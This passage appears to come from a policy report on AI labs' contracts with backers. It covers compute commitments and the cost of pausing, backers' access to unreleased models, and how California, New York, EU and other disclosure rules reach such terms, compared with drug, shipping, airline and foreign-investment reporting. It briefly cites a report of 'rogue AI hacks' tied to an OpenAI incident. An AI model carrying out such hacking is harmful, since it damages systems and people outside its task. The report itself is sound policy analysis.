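Investors could not check SpaceX's side because the company did not file the agreements. At the end of May, SEC staff asked whether it had considered filing them. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX argued for leaving them out on the grounds that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The contract was important to SpaceX's business, but the short notice period made it easier to argue that SpaceX did not substantially depend on the customer. Anthropic's prospectus later described longer terms, under which notice could not be given until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Neither the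 May press release nor any confirmed passage in the filings supports Musk's description.

The exit right that the companies disclosed may give SpaceX more power than the condition Musk described, because it does not require SpaceX to show that Claude has harmed anyone. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* observed that a short term would let SpaceX take the capacity back if it needed more for training its own model, Grok. The main difference is that a right to reclaim computing after serious harm might take effect at once, whereas an ordinary exit gives Anthropic three months to move its work elsewhere.

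### Do fixed commitments discourage a pause?

A lab that has promised to buy computing for years ahead owes the money whether or not it pauses developing or selling its models. The commitment adds no new cost to a pause, but it removes the saving that a company normally makes when it does less. The argument that such a lab cannot afford to pause is therefore partly right, though people who make it often misstate what the commitment does.

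About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year starting October 2026, or an average of $5.9 billion a month. That is roughly four times its average monthly spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, based on the share of revenue that Zinner reported, although the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing.

Suppose Anthropic paused for six months. The example assumes revenue of $6 billion a month, because revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year and was growing quickly. It also assumes that Anthropic spends all $5.9 billion a month on computing and can't cancel any of it, and that half of the computing is for training and half for serving customers. The table compares the result with that of an imaginary lab that pays only for the computing it uses.

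| Six-month pause | Sales lost | Computing saved if the lab pays only for use | Net cost if it pays only for use | Net cost with fixed commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back one new model, and sales are 10% lower | $3.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Stops training but keeps selling existing models | None at first | $17.7 billion | A saving of $17.7 billion | None |
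| Stops training and all sales | $36.0 billion | $35.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $36.0 billion |

The commitments matter least in the mildest pause, which is holding back one model. They add $1.8 billion to the cost of that pause, a small amount next to six months of revenue. They matter most if the lab stops everything. Anthropic would lose $36 billion if it closed for six months, while a lab that paid only for what it used would lose little beyond wages and other overheads.

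The middle row is less obvious. A lab that stopped training would have spare chips. Anthropic has been short of capacity for its customers, so it could use those chips to serve more of them, and a halt in training might raise its revenue for a while. It would lose revenue later if competitors released better models and customers left.

#### What a lab could do about the bill

The simplest answer to the argument is that Anthropic has cash. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale, enough to cover payments of $5.9 billion a month for almost 20 months with no revenue. This estimate leaves out wages and other costs, and it assumes that Anthropic would spend the whole sum on those payments rather than on growth.

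The cash would also last less time after the first year, when roughly $829 billion of the commitments falls due. Even if the payments were spread evenly until April 2036, when the Amazon contract ends, they would come to about $8.1 billion a month, and the same cash would last 14 months. Sean points out that the lab pays only as suppliers deliver capacity, so delays in building data centres would postpone some of the bills, but a lab cannot count on those delays happening when it wants to pause.

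Some of the commitments are easier to end. From early 2027 Anthropic can leave its SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice. It would pay about $9.3 billion during the notice period, at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month that Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the prospectus.

Anthropic might find someone else to use the rest of the capacity. Documents in the FTC study suggested that one backer could resell or reuse a lab's capacity, and a supplier that can do this loses little by releasing the lab from part of its commitment. But resale works best when only one lab pauses, and the most likely buyers are then its competitors, who could use the chips to develop the kind of model the lab had decided to hold back. If every lab paused together, the capacity would have few buyers and its price would fall.

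Labs and backers also renegotiate. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026, and SpaceX and Anthropic changed theirs within months of signing. Such changes require concessions, and OpenAI's in October 2025 included its $250 billion promise to Azure. By the end of that year, Foley reports, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. A backer expecting that much money from one customer has good reason both to keep the customer solvent and to dislike a long interruption.

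Fixed commitments therefore seem unlikely to prevent a lab with as much cash as Anthropic from delaying a model by a few months. They are a more serious obstacle to a complete stop lasting a year or more, and they would constrain a lab more if it had not just raised so much money.

#### Funding that depends on sales

When a lab's funding depends on its revenue, a pause can directly reduce what the lab receives. Rijo found revenue targets in Anthropic's agreement with Google. If a pause pushed Anthropic's sales below those targets, Google could defer the remaining conditional funding, roughly $10 billion.

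That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November, so Google has less leverage than it had before the share sale. The targets are redacted, so outsiders cannot calculate how long or deep a pause would make Anthropic miss them. There is no public evidence that Google has deferred any money or threatened to.

#### Evidence of pressure

Some critics think growing financial stakes have already made labs less willing to pause. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces changes in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases the safeguards a model needs on its capabilities. The original policy implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, but reserved the right to change course if other developers did not make similar commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that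 grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The commentary notes that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy.

The timing suggests that backers may have influenced the policy, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously over these years, so any change to the policy would have come at a higher valuation than the last. Competition from other labs, or a better understanding of which thresholds were useful, could have led to the same revisions. To show that a contract played a part, someone would need internal documents in which Anthropic's managers discussed the contract in connection with the revisions.

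The closest example of such evidence is Mira Murati's testimony that OpenAI expanded its sales teams to keep receiving Microsoft's money. She did not connect that funding condition to the release of any particular model.

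## Do AI safety laws already reach these terms?

No AI safety law now in force requires labs to routinely hand over or summarise their contracts with backers. Some laws require labs to disclose related facts, such as whether a lab has supplied a model to anyone else, who owns much of the lab, or who influences its release decisions. Some safety-relevant terms fall within or close to these requirements, but purely financial terms fall almost entirely outside them.

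### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic earned more than 30 times that amount in the first half of 2026.

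A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, so funding or hosting another company's model does not make it one. Google, for example, may have duties for its own models but has none for Claude. A backer that further trained a lab's model might be an exception, because the law counts computing used to modify an earlier model.

#### Access before release

A lab can "deploy" a model under SB 53 without launching it publicly. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a lab deploys a model when it makes it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying", or for combining with other software. If OpenAI gave Microsoft an unreleased model to build into a product, OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it handed over the model.

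The report must describe the model's intended uses and the general restrictions on its use, and summarize the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not have to name anyone who received the model. Readers could therefore learn that a model existed and that the lab had tested it, but not that a backer was already using it.

SB 53 also exempts access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. The FTC found that some partnerships let cloud companies test a lab's technology, and such access would probably be exempt. A backer might test a model partly to decide which products to build with it, and the lab would be the first to judge which purpose was primary.

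Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to explain how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A transfer that a contract allows is authorised, so a lab could fully describe these protections without disclosing that a backer was entitled to a copy of the weights.

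A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law. The duty covers "internal use of its frontier models", which most naturally means use inside the lab. If Microsoft ran an unreleased OpenAI model only within Microsoft, OpenAI could argue that this was not OpenAI's internal use.

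#### Other safety-relevant terms

The framework must describe the lab's internal governance and how it reviews risks when deciding whether to deploy a model. A lab whose backer sat on a joint review board, as Microsoft did with OpenAI, would find it hard to describe that process fully without mentioning the board. But the law requires a description of the lab's "approach", and a lab could argue that a general account of its own procedures is enough.

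SB 53 also requires labs to explain the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. A lab could comply without mentioning a commercial trigger such as the AGI clause, unless it used the same threshold to assess catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require a lab to report that a supplier can withdraw computing power or that a pause would leave the lab paying for unused capacity.

The ban on misleading statements might reach some of these terms indirectly. Suppose a lab published a framework promising to withdraw a model if it proved dangerous, but its backer had an irrevocable licence to keep selling that model. The promise might be materially misleading about how the lab managed catastrophic risk. The lab would have a defence if the promise was reasonable and made in good faith.

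A contract term is also not a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most parts of that definition require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not even cover OpenAI's hacking incident earlier in 2026.

#### Employees, investigators and penalties

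The state could still learn about a contract from an employee. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a developer may not use a policy or contract to stop certain employees from telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reasonably believed that a backer's access created such a danger could report it despite a confidentiality agreement. These reports are also exempt from the records law.

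An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, with a summary sent to the Attorney General. Auditors checking a lab's security might have needed to know which outsiders could obtain its weights, but legislators dropped the audit requirement.

The Attorney General can also demand documents during an investigation. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A contract with a backer could be relevant to such an investigation if, for example, the backer controlled the systems involved. As with a lawsuit, the information would come only after something had gone wrong.

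The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. Anthropic earned $1 million about every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. This helps explain the gap in the law, which focuses on how a lab manages risk and covers a backer's rights only if the lab treats them as part of that work.

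### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments copied much of SB 53, including its definition of "deploy" and the exception for evaluation, so the same arguments about a backer's early access apply. The framework New York requires must describe the lab's practices "in detail", which gives a lab slightly less room than SB 53 does to leave out a backer's role in a release decision.

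#### The ownership statement

Unlike California, New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

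A privately held lab must list everyone who beneficially owns "a five percent or greater interest" in it, as well as anyone who did in the previous five years. If the lab or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more, according to the codified text on the New York State Senate website.

Anthropic completed its share sale six weeks before the law takes effect. If it had stayed private, it would have had to list Amazon and Google, since the statute refers to an "interest", not to votes. As a listed company, it can omit both because each owns far less than half. Anthropic's prospectus already gives their stakes, so the public loses little for now, but New York will not have its own updated record of them.

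OpenAI was still private in early December. If it remains so, it will have to list Microsoft in its statement, because Microsoft's stake is well above 5%. OpenAI must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. A licence does not transfer ownership, so a change in Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models would not require a new statement.

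The statute is unclear about how much of the ownership statement the public can see. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The law specifically withholds only the contact details, so the office might also publish the owners' names, but it has no clear duty to. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from freedom of information requests, but does not mention ownership statements. A journalist could therefore request one, although general exemptions for commercial secrets might still apply.

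#### Room for new rules

The office could ask for more without a new law. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate section lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would make AI safer or more transparent. Officials could try to use either power to require a summary of a backer's rights to unreleased models. California officials are to recommend changes to three definitions, but legislators there would have to decide whether to add a duty like this.

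A lab might challenge such a rule because the statute's examples, which include information about past incidents and copies of safety frameworks, relate more to risk management than to commercial contracts. But the list is explicitly open-ended, and who can run a powerful model plainly affects safety. A rule limited to access and release would be easier to defend than one covering prices and spending commitments.

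The department has the experience to write detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement, which is trivial for a large lab. The ban on operating without a current statement matters more, because a lab would not want to risk its New York business to hide a shareholder's name.

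### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them, reduce their risks and keep them secure.

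Developers must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, which include the model's "methods of distribution" and its licence. Those words could cover a private licence to a backer. A developer might argue that they refer only to the standard terms for ordinary users, and the Act does not settle the point.

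The Commission's power to request information is broader. Under Article 91 it can demand the documentation and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". If it doubted that a lab was protecting its weights, it could reasonably ask which backers held copies and on what terms. It would find it harder to justify asking to see a minimum spending commitment, since the Act does not require a lab to be able to afford a pause.

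Whether the Act applies to a backer's early access also depends on where and why the lab supplies the model. Most duties begin when a developer first supplies a model for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity. Supplying a model privately to a backer's European business might count, but keeping a copy in an American data centre for research probably would not.

An Article 91 request would not make a contract public, because officials must not disclose trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in the American states. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million. The Commission can also fine a lab for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers, so it has a realistic way to obtain a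 contract once it knows what to ask for.

#### The code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Its safety and security chapter comes closer than any other current rule to covering a backer's say over a model's release.

Signatories must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. The framework has to describe whether "input from external actors" influences decisions to develop, release or use a model, and by what process. The code mentions governments as an example, but a backer is also an external actor. If a contract let a backer review or delay a release, the lab should describe the arrangement but would not have to attach the contract.

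The code also requires signatories to keep a secure internal register of where they store unreleased weights. A complete register would include copies in a backer's data centres. Because the register is internal, the AI Office would have to request it. The locations listed would also not show whether the backer could use the weights or was only storing them.

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. So the public may never see a description of a backer's influence, even if the AI Office has read it.

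### The revoked US reporting rule

For a little over a year, a US reporting requirement addressed one of these terms more directly than any current law does. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report, among other things, "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the measures protecting them.

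The word "possession" matters because a backer can hold a copy of a model it does not own, as Microsoft did with GPT-3. A similar transfer of a model above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would have been reportable, whether or not the public could use the model yet.

The order would not have covered a backer that used a model through the lab's own servers, since the backer would not possess the weights. It probably also would not have covered a backer's unexercised right to obtain the weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, but not whether they could take the capacity away from a lab.

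The reports went to the government in confidence under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order is useful evidence that a government can ask who holds a model's weights without collecting the whole contract. It is weaker evidence that such reporting works, because the order was in force too briefly and the reports stayed confidential.

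### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI also has duties that apply to no other lab, under its October 2025 memorandum with California's Attorney General and a statement of no objection that Delaware's Attorney General published the next day. Both officials had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they oversee charities.

Delaware's statement confirms that the OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including stopping a release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. It would therefore be improper for a director to vote to release a dangerous model because a delay would cost OpenAI money from a backer.

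These promises limit what OpenAI's directors can do, but they do not require OpenAI to report what it has promised its backers. Delaware's Attorney General is to receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. A contract giving a backer a veto over releases might count as such a change, while a change to a licence or a computing agreement probably would not. Either official could still ask about a contract that seemed to conflict with the committee's powers.

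### Embedded assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

That access would include a contract with Amazon or Google only if ordinary employees could read it, and companies usually restrict such contracts to a few executives, lawyers and finance staff. METR's staff might more easily notice a contract's effects, such as a backer's engineers using an unreleased model.

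In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation's access to contracts depends on the scope it agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Both arrangements are voluntary, and an assessor that found a worrying term would have no legal power to make the lab produce the rest of the contract.

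### Other states and new bills

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. It starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a bill specifically requiring labs or their backers to disclose investment or computing agreements. The nearest new proposal comes from Bonta and a California state senator, who want to set "speed limits" on AI. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the proposal's aims as slowing AI development and managing its risks better. If it became law, legislators would have a stronger reason to ask about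 compute commitments, since a lab might have to slow down while still paying for capacity it had promised to buy.

The EU's Digital Markets Act does not fill the gap either, because its Article 14 covers only deals that transfer control of a business.

### Which rules reach which terms

In the table, "covered" means the rule's wording requires a lab to report the main fact about a term, even if the contract stays private. "Arguable" means the wording could apply to the term, or officials could probably demand to see it while checking compliance. The ratings are interpretations of the texts, since no court appears to have applied any of these rules to a backer's contract.

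| Rule | Access to unreleased models or weights | Rights triggered by capability | Backer's say over release | Withdrawal of money or computing | Commitments that make a pause costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, without further rules | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Arguable | Arguable, if part of a model's licence | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
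| EU code of practice | Arguable | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Covered, for weights a backer held | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |

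## How do other industries report private agreements?

US law requires drug makers, shipping lines, airlines and some foreign investors to report certain private deals, because those deals can harm people who did not sign them. AI safety laws do not yet require such reports from labs and their backers. The reporting rules differ in who can read the contracts and what officials can do about them. The rule for drug makers has produced the most useful evidence on whether reporting changes what companies do.

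### Patent settlements between drug makers

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a patented drug can challenge the patent, and the brand-name manufacturer may then sue. Some of these disputes end in a "pay-for-delay" settlement, in which the manufacturer pays the challenger to delay selling the generic. Both companies can profit from this at patients' expense, since generic drugs typically cost 80 to 85% less than the originals, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-693*.

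The Medicare Prescription Drug, Improvement, and Modernization Act of 2003 requires brand-name and generic drug makers to file settlements with each other that concern the manufacture, marketing or sale of either company's drug. Both companies must send the full text to the FTC and the Justice Department within 10 business days of signing, according to the law as published on govinfo, a federal publishing site. In 2018 Congress extended the requirement to biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made from living cells.

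The Act makes it hard for companies to avoid disclosing important terms by putting them in a separate agreement. They must also file any agreement on which the settlement depends, any other agreement they signed within 30 days of it, and a written description of anything they agreed orally. They do not have to file contracts that deal only with raw materials, equipment and facilities, employment and consulting, or packaging.

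The public cannot read the filings, but Congress can obtain them and the agencies can use them in legal proceedings. The agencies do not approve or reject settlements, and to stop one they have to use ordinary competition law. Goodwin Procter's *Federal Trade Commission Review* (2018), a law firm's annotated copy of the statute, shows that filing creates no presumption of wrongdoing and that the agencies can still challenge a settlement after years of doing nothing.

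A company that fails to file faces a daily penalty. Congress set the maximum at $11,000, and eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) gives the current maximum as $18,768. A company that didn't file for a full year would therefore owe at most about $6.9 million.

#### A side deal that one company hid

The first penalty case shows why it helps to make both companies file. In 2006 Bristol-Myers Squibb tried to settle a dispute with Apotex over Plavix, its best-selling blood thinner. The settlement included a promise that Bristol-Myers Squibb would not launch its own generic version for six months, which would have left Apotex as the only generic seller. After the FTC asked about the promise, Bristol-Myers Squibb withdrew the settlement and filed a new version without it.

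Apotex filed the new version too, but added in a cover letter that Bristol-Myers Squibb had made the same promise orally. Bristol-Myers Squibb then certified under oath that the written agreement was complete. It pleaded guilty to two counts of perjury in 2007 and paid a $1 million fine, followed by a $2.1 million civil penalty in 2009. If Bristol-Myers Squibb had been the only company required to file, the FTC might never have learned of the promise.

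In 2011 the FTC found that Sanofi, Watson and Synthon had failed to report agreements over the sleeping pill Ambien CR. It sent them advisory letters instead of seeking a penalty, partly because the omission did not seem deliberate or harmful.

#### Payments before and after the Supreme Court's ruling

The FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission under the Medicare Prescription Drug* counts the settlements filed each year. The third column below counts those that both restricted the generic drug and included a payment to its manufacturer. It leaves out settlements in which the only payment was less than $7 million for legal fees. Fiscal years end in September.

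| Fiscal year | Final settlements | Restriction and payment | Legal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | Filing duty begins |
| 2005 | 11 | 3 | |
| 2008 | 66 | 15 | |
| 2010 | 113 | 17 | |
| 2012 | 140 | 33 | |
| 2013 | 145 | 15 | Supreme Court rules in June |
| 2014 | 160 | 11 | |
| 2016 | 232 | 1 | |
| 2019 | 194 | 3 | Duty widened to cover side deals within 30 days |
| 2021 | 199 | 0 | |

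Drug makers had to file their settlements throughout this period, yet the number with payments rose from none to 33 in eight years. This was partly because companies settled more often, but the share of settlements with payments also rose, to 24%. The FTC had not seen deals like the three made in 2005 since 1999. Companies had therefore stopped making such deals before they were required to file them and resumed afterward, so the filing requirement alone did not deter them.

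In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court confirmed that competition law applies to patent settlements and that some payments may be illegal. The count fell to 11 in the first full fiscal year after the ruling and never exceeded three from 2016 onwards. The timing makes the ruling the most likely main cause. The Court ruled more than eight months into fiscal 2013, so some of the fall may have come before the ruling, as companies might already have been holding back while it considered the case.

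The filings probably made the ruling more effective, since a company that paid a competitor knew the FTC would read the contract. But every company in the market had to file, so there is no comparison group that faced only the ruling. The FTC has also brought few enforcement actions. Drug Topics (2024) described a study that found 11 over patent settlements between 2000 and 2022, while companies filed 2,405 final settlements between fiscal 2004 and 2021.

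The zero for 2021 does not prove that payments for delay had ended. According to the FTC, settlements grew more complex after the ruling, and companies replaced outright payments with terms that might have the same effect. In 2021 its staff found "possible compensation" in 17 settlements. Eleven of these limited how much the generic company could sell, which can keep both companies' prices high. Staff could not tell from the contracts alone whether such terms harmed competition, because that depends on the market for each drug. They noticed the new terms only because they had the full text, and a form that asked companies whether they had paid a competitor would have missed them.

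The public learns about these trends slowly. Wilson Sonsini's *Navigating Pharmaceutical Patent Settlements and Reverse Payments* (2025) notes that the FTC published its reports for fiscal 2018 to 2021 together in January 2025. By then, the oldest figures were more than six years old.

### Agreements between shipping lines

Shipping lines that compete on the same routes may agree on rates, share space on ships or coordinate their sailings. Under the Shipping Act, they must file a full copy of such an agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission, or a detailed memorandum if the agreement is oral.

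Within seven days of a filing, the Commission must send a notice of it to the Federal Register and ask interested people for relevant information, according to Justia's *Commission action* (2020). Importers and exporters can therefore object before an agreement starts to affect what they pay. The agreements are largely public, but the law keeps much of the supporting information confidential. Shipping lines also submit some material confidentially, such as voluntary guidelines for contracts with customers (govinfo).

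Under the statute, as PolicyRisk's *Commission Action* summarises it, an agreement generally takes effect 45 days after filing or 30 days after the notice appears, whichever is later. The Commission must reject an agreement that lacks the required contents. For example, the agreement of a conference, a group of carriers that sets common rates, must let members leave without penalty after reasonable notice. If an agreement meets these requirements but would unreasonably raise costs or reduce service, the Commission has to ask a court to stop it.

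Carriers that act on an unfiled agreement risk civil penalties for each day they do so. Filing also benefits them, because the chapter of the law reproduced by govinfo exempts filed agreements from competition law once they take effect. A secret agreement on rates would not be exempt, which could cost a carrier far more than the civil penalties.

### Joint ventures between large airlines

Large US airlines must give the Department of Transportation "a complete copy of the joint venture agreement and all related agreements" at least 30 days before certain joint ventures take effect, according to the text of the requirement on govinfo. These ventures include code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights under its own flight number, and arrangements in which one airline reserves blocks of seats on another's planes. The requirement can also cover other cooperation that affects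 more than 15% of the seat miles large airlines offer.

The Department can extend the wait to 150 days for code-sharing deals and 60 days for others, or end it early. PolicyRisk's *Joint Venture Agreements* notes that the Department must publish its reasons for an extension. The public may therefore learn officials' concerns without seeing the contract, which the section does not require the Department to publish.

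The waiting period gives the Department time to examine a deal but no separate power to block it. Officials who still object when it ends must rely on other aviation or competition laws. An airline that does not submit its agreement is subject to the general civil penalties in aviation law.

### Foreign investment and national security

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments that might threaten national security. According to Floyd (2025), the government's widening idea of national security now includes industries such as AI.

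Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Penalties and Stronger Enforcement Authorities on Foreign Investment in U.S* explains that most filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) are voluntary, but foreign investors must report some investments in companies that develop "critical technologies", a category drawn mainly from export controls. They must file at least 30 days before the investment closes. They can start with a short declaration containing basic information, and CFIUS must respond within 30 days of accepting it. CFIUS can then request a longer notice.

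The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS CMS Privacy Act Notice* confirms that CFIUS review extends to certain non-controlling investments. Under CFIUS regulations, an investment in a sensitive business can qualify even without votes if it brings a board or observer seat, a role in certain important decisions, or access to significant unpublished technical information. US merger notification, by contrast, depends largely on voting shares.

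CFIUS keeps the filings confidential, but it has the strongest powers of the four authorities. It can attach conditions to an investment, and the president can block or reverse one. The penalty for failing to make a mandatory filing can reach the value of the transaction, according to CFIUS. A 2024 rule raised the maximum penalty for a serious misstatement from $250,000 to $5 million, Davis Polk reported.

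The committee imposed only two civil penalties between 1975 and 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement Efforts on Foreign Investment in U.S. Increasing*, though it has imposed several since. The low number could mean that nearly everyone complied or that officials seldom looked for violations. The recent increase followed new spending on enforcement, which makes the second explanation more plausible for at least some of the earlier years.

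### Four choices in designing a duty

| Duty | Public or confidential? | When must companies file? | Whole contract or summary? | Information only or power to block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug settlements | Confidential, with public totals | Within 10 business days after signing | Whole contract, side deals and oral terms | Information only |
| Shipping agreements | Largely public | After agreeing, but before the deal takes effect | Whole contract | Can delay; needs a court to block |
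| Airline joint ventures | Reasons for a longer wait are public | At least 30 days before the deal takes effect | Whole contract and related agreements | Can delay; needs other laws to block |
| Foreign investment | Confidential | At least 30 days before closing, if mandatory | Summary first, more on request | Can impose conditions; president can block |

Regulators can more easily demand complete agreements if they keep them confidential. Drug makers give the FTC complete contracts, whereas companies that publish contracts through the SEC may first black out parts of them. But when agreements are confidential, outsiders cannot correct or add to what officials know. Shipping regulators, by contrast, get help from customers, who may understand better than officials how an agreement would affect a particular route.

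Filing an agreement after signing it does not delay the deal, and it works well enough when officials can undo the harm later. A court can cancel a promise to keep a generic drug off the market, but it would be much harder to recover an AI model's weights from a company that had already copied and studied them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Companies spread the terms of AI contracts across several documents, as they do with drug settlements. Under a rule like the one for drug makers, Amazon and OpenAI would have to file their unpublished Joint Collaboration Agreement along with the investment agreement that depends on it.

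A reporting duty tied to the contract would also cover later changes, which merger notification generally misses when no shares change hands. The lab and its backer could each file, as drug makers do, so that officials could compare the two filings.

The drug law's exemptions would work less well for AI labs. The law sensibly exempts contracts for equipment and facilities, because they rarely affect when a generic drug goes on sale. But a lab gets its computing through such contracts, and they may let a backer take it away. A rule that copied the exemption word for word could miss SpaceX's lease of a data centre to Anthropic.

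FTC staff also know roughly what to look for in a drug settlement, because a payment combined with a delay has a fairly predictable effect on prices. AI contracts have no equally reliable warning sign. Giving a backer early access to a model can make the model safer or less safe, so an official would need to know about the backer's security and plans as well as its contractual rights.

The larger difference is that a safety authority that received AI contracts today would often have less power to act on them than the FTC had over drug settlements before 2013. The FTC could read the settlements, but it was unclear whether it could stop the payments in them, and the payments became more common. No general law limits an AI backer's access to unreleased models or its say over their release. The filings could still help the authority decide which models to test or which questions to ask, but the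 drug figures give little reason to expect companies to change their terms just because an official can read them.

The parties to large AI contracts would also be harder to keep anonymous. The FTC receives about 200 final drug settlements a year, so it can publish totals that reveal nothing about a particular company. Only a few labs and backers sign the largest AI contracts, so a statement that one contract included a right to unreleased weights might identify the parties. FTC staff had the same difficulty in their study of three AI partnerships.

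Waiting periods would also hurt labs more than they hurt most airlines. A 45-day wait like the one for shipping agreements would have delayed Anthropic's May 2026 deal with SpaceX and prolonged Anthropic's capacity shortage.

The foreign investment rules come closest to addressing the concern about access, since they cover what an investor can see and influence. But they apply only to foreign investors. They could cover a backer like SoftBank, the Japanese investor in OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are American, so CFIUS would not review their rights to a lab's technology, however extensive.

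Shipping lines gain an exemption from competition law by filing their agreements. Without a similar reward, labs would have less reason to cooperate, so a disclosure duty would depend more on its penalties. For a $15 billion investment, the size of Amazon's first payment to OpenAI, a penalty modelled on the CFIUS rule could reach the full $15 billion, while one modelled on the drug law would have to accrue for more than 2,000 years to reach that amount.

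## Should safety-relevant terms be reportable, and to whom?

Penalties matter only if legislators require labs and their backers to report something. The case for such a requirement rests on the few terms that are relevant to safety.

### Why outsiders might need these terms

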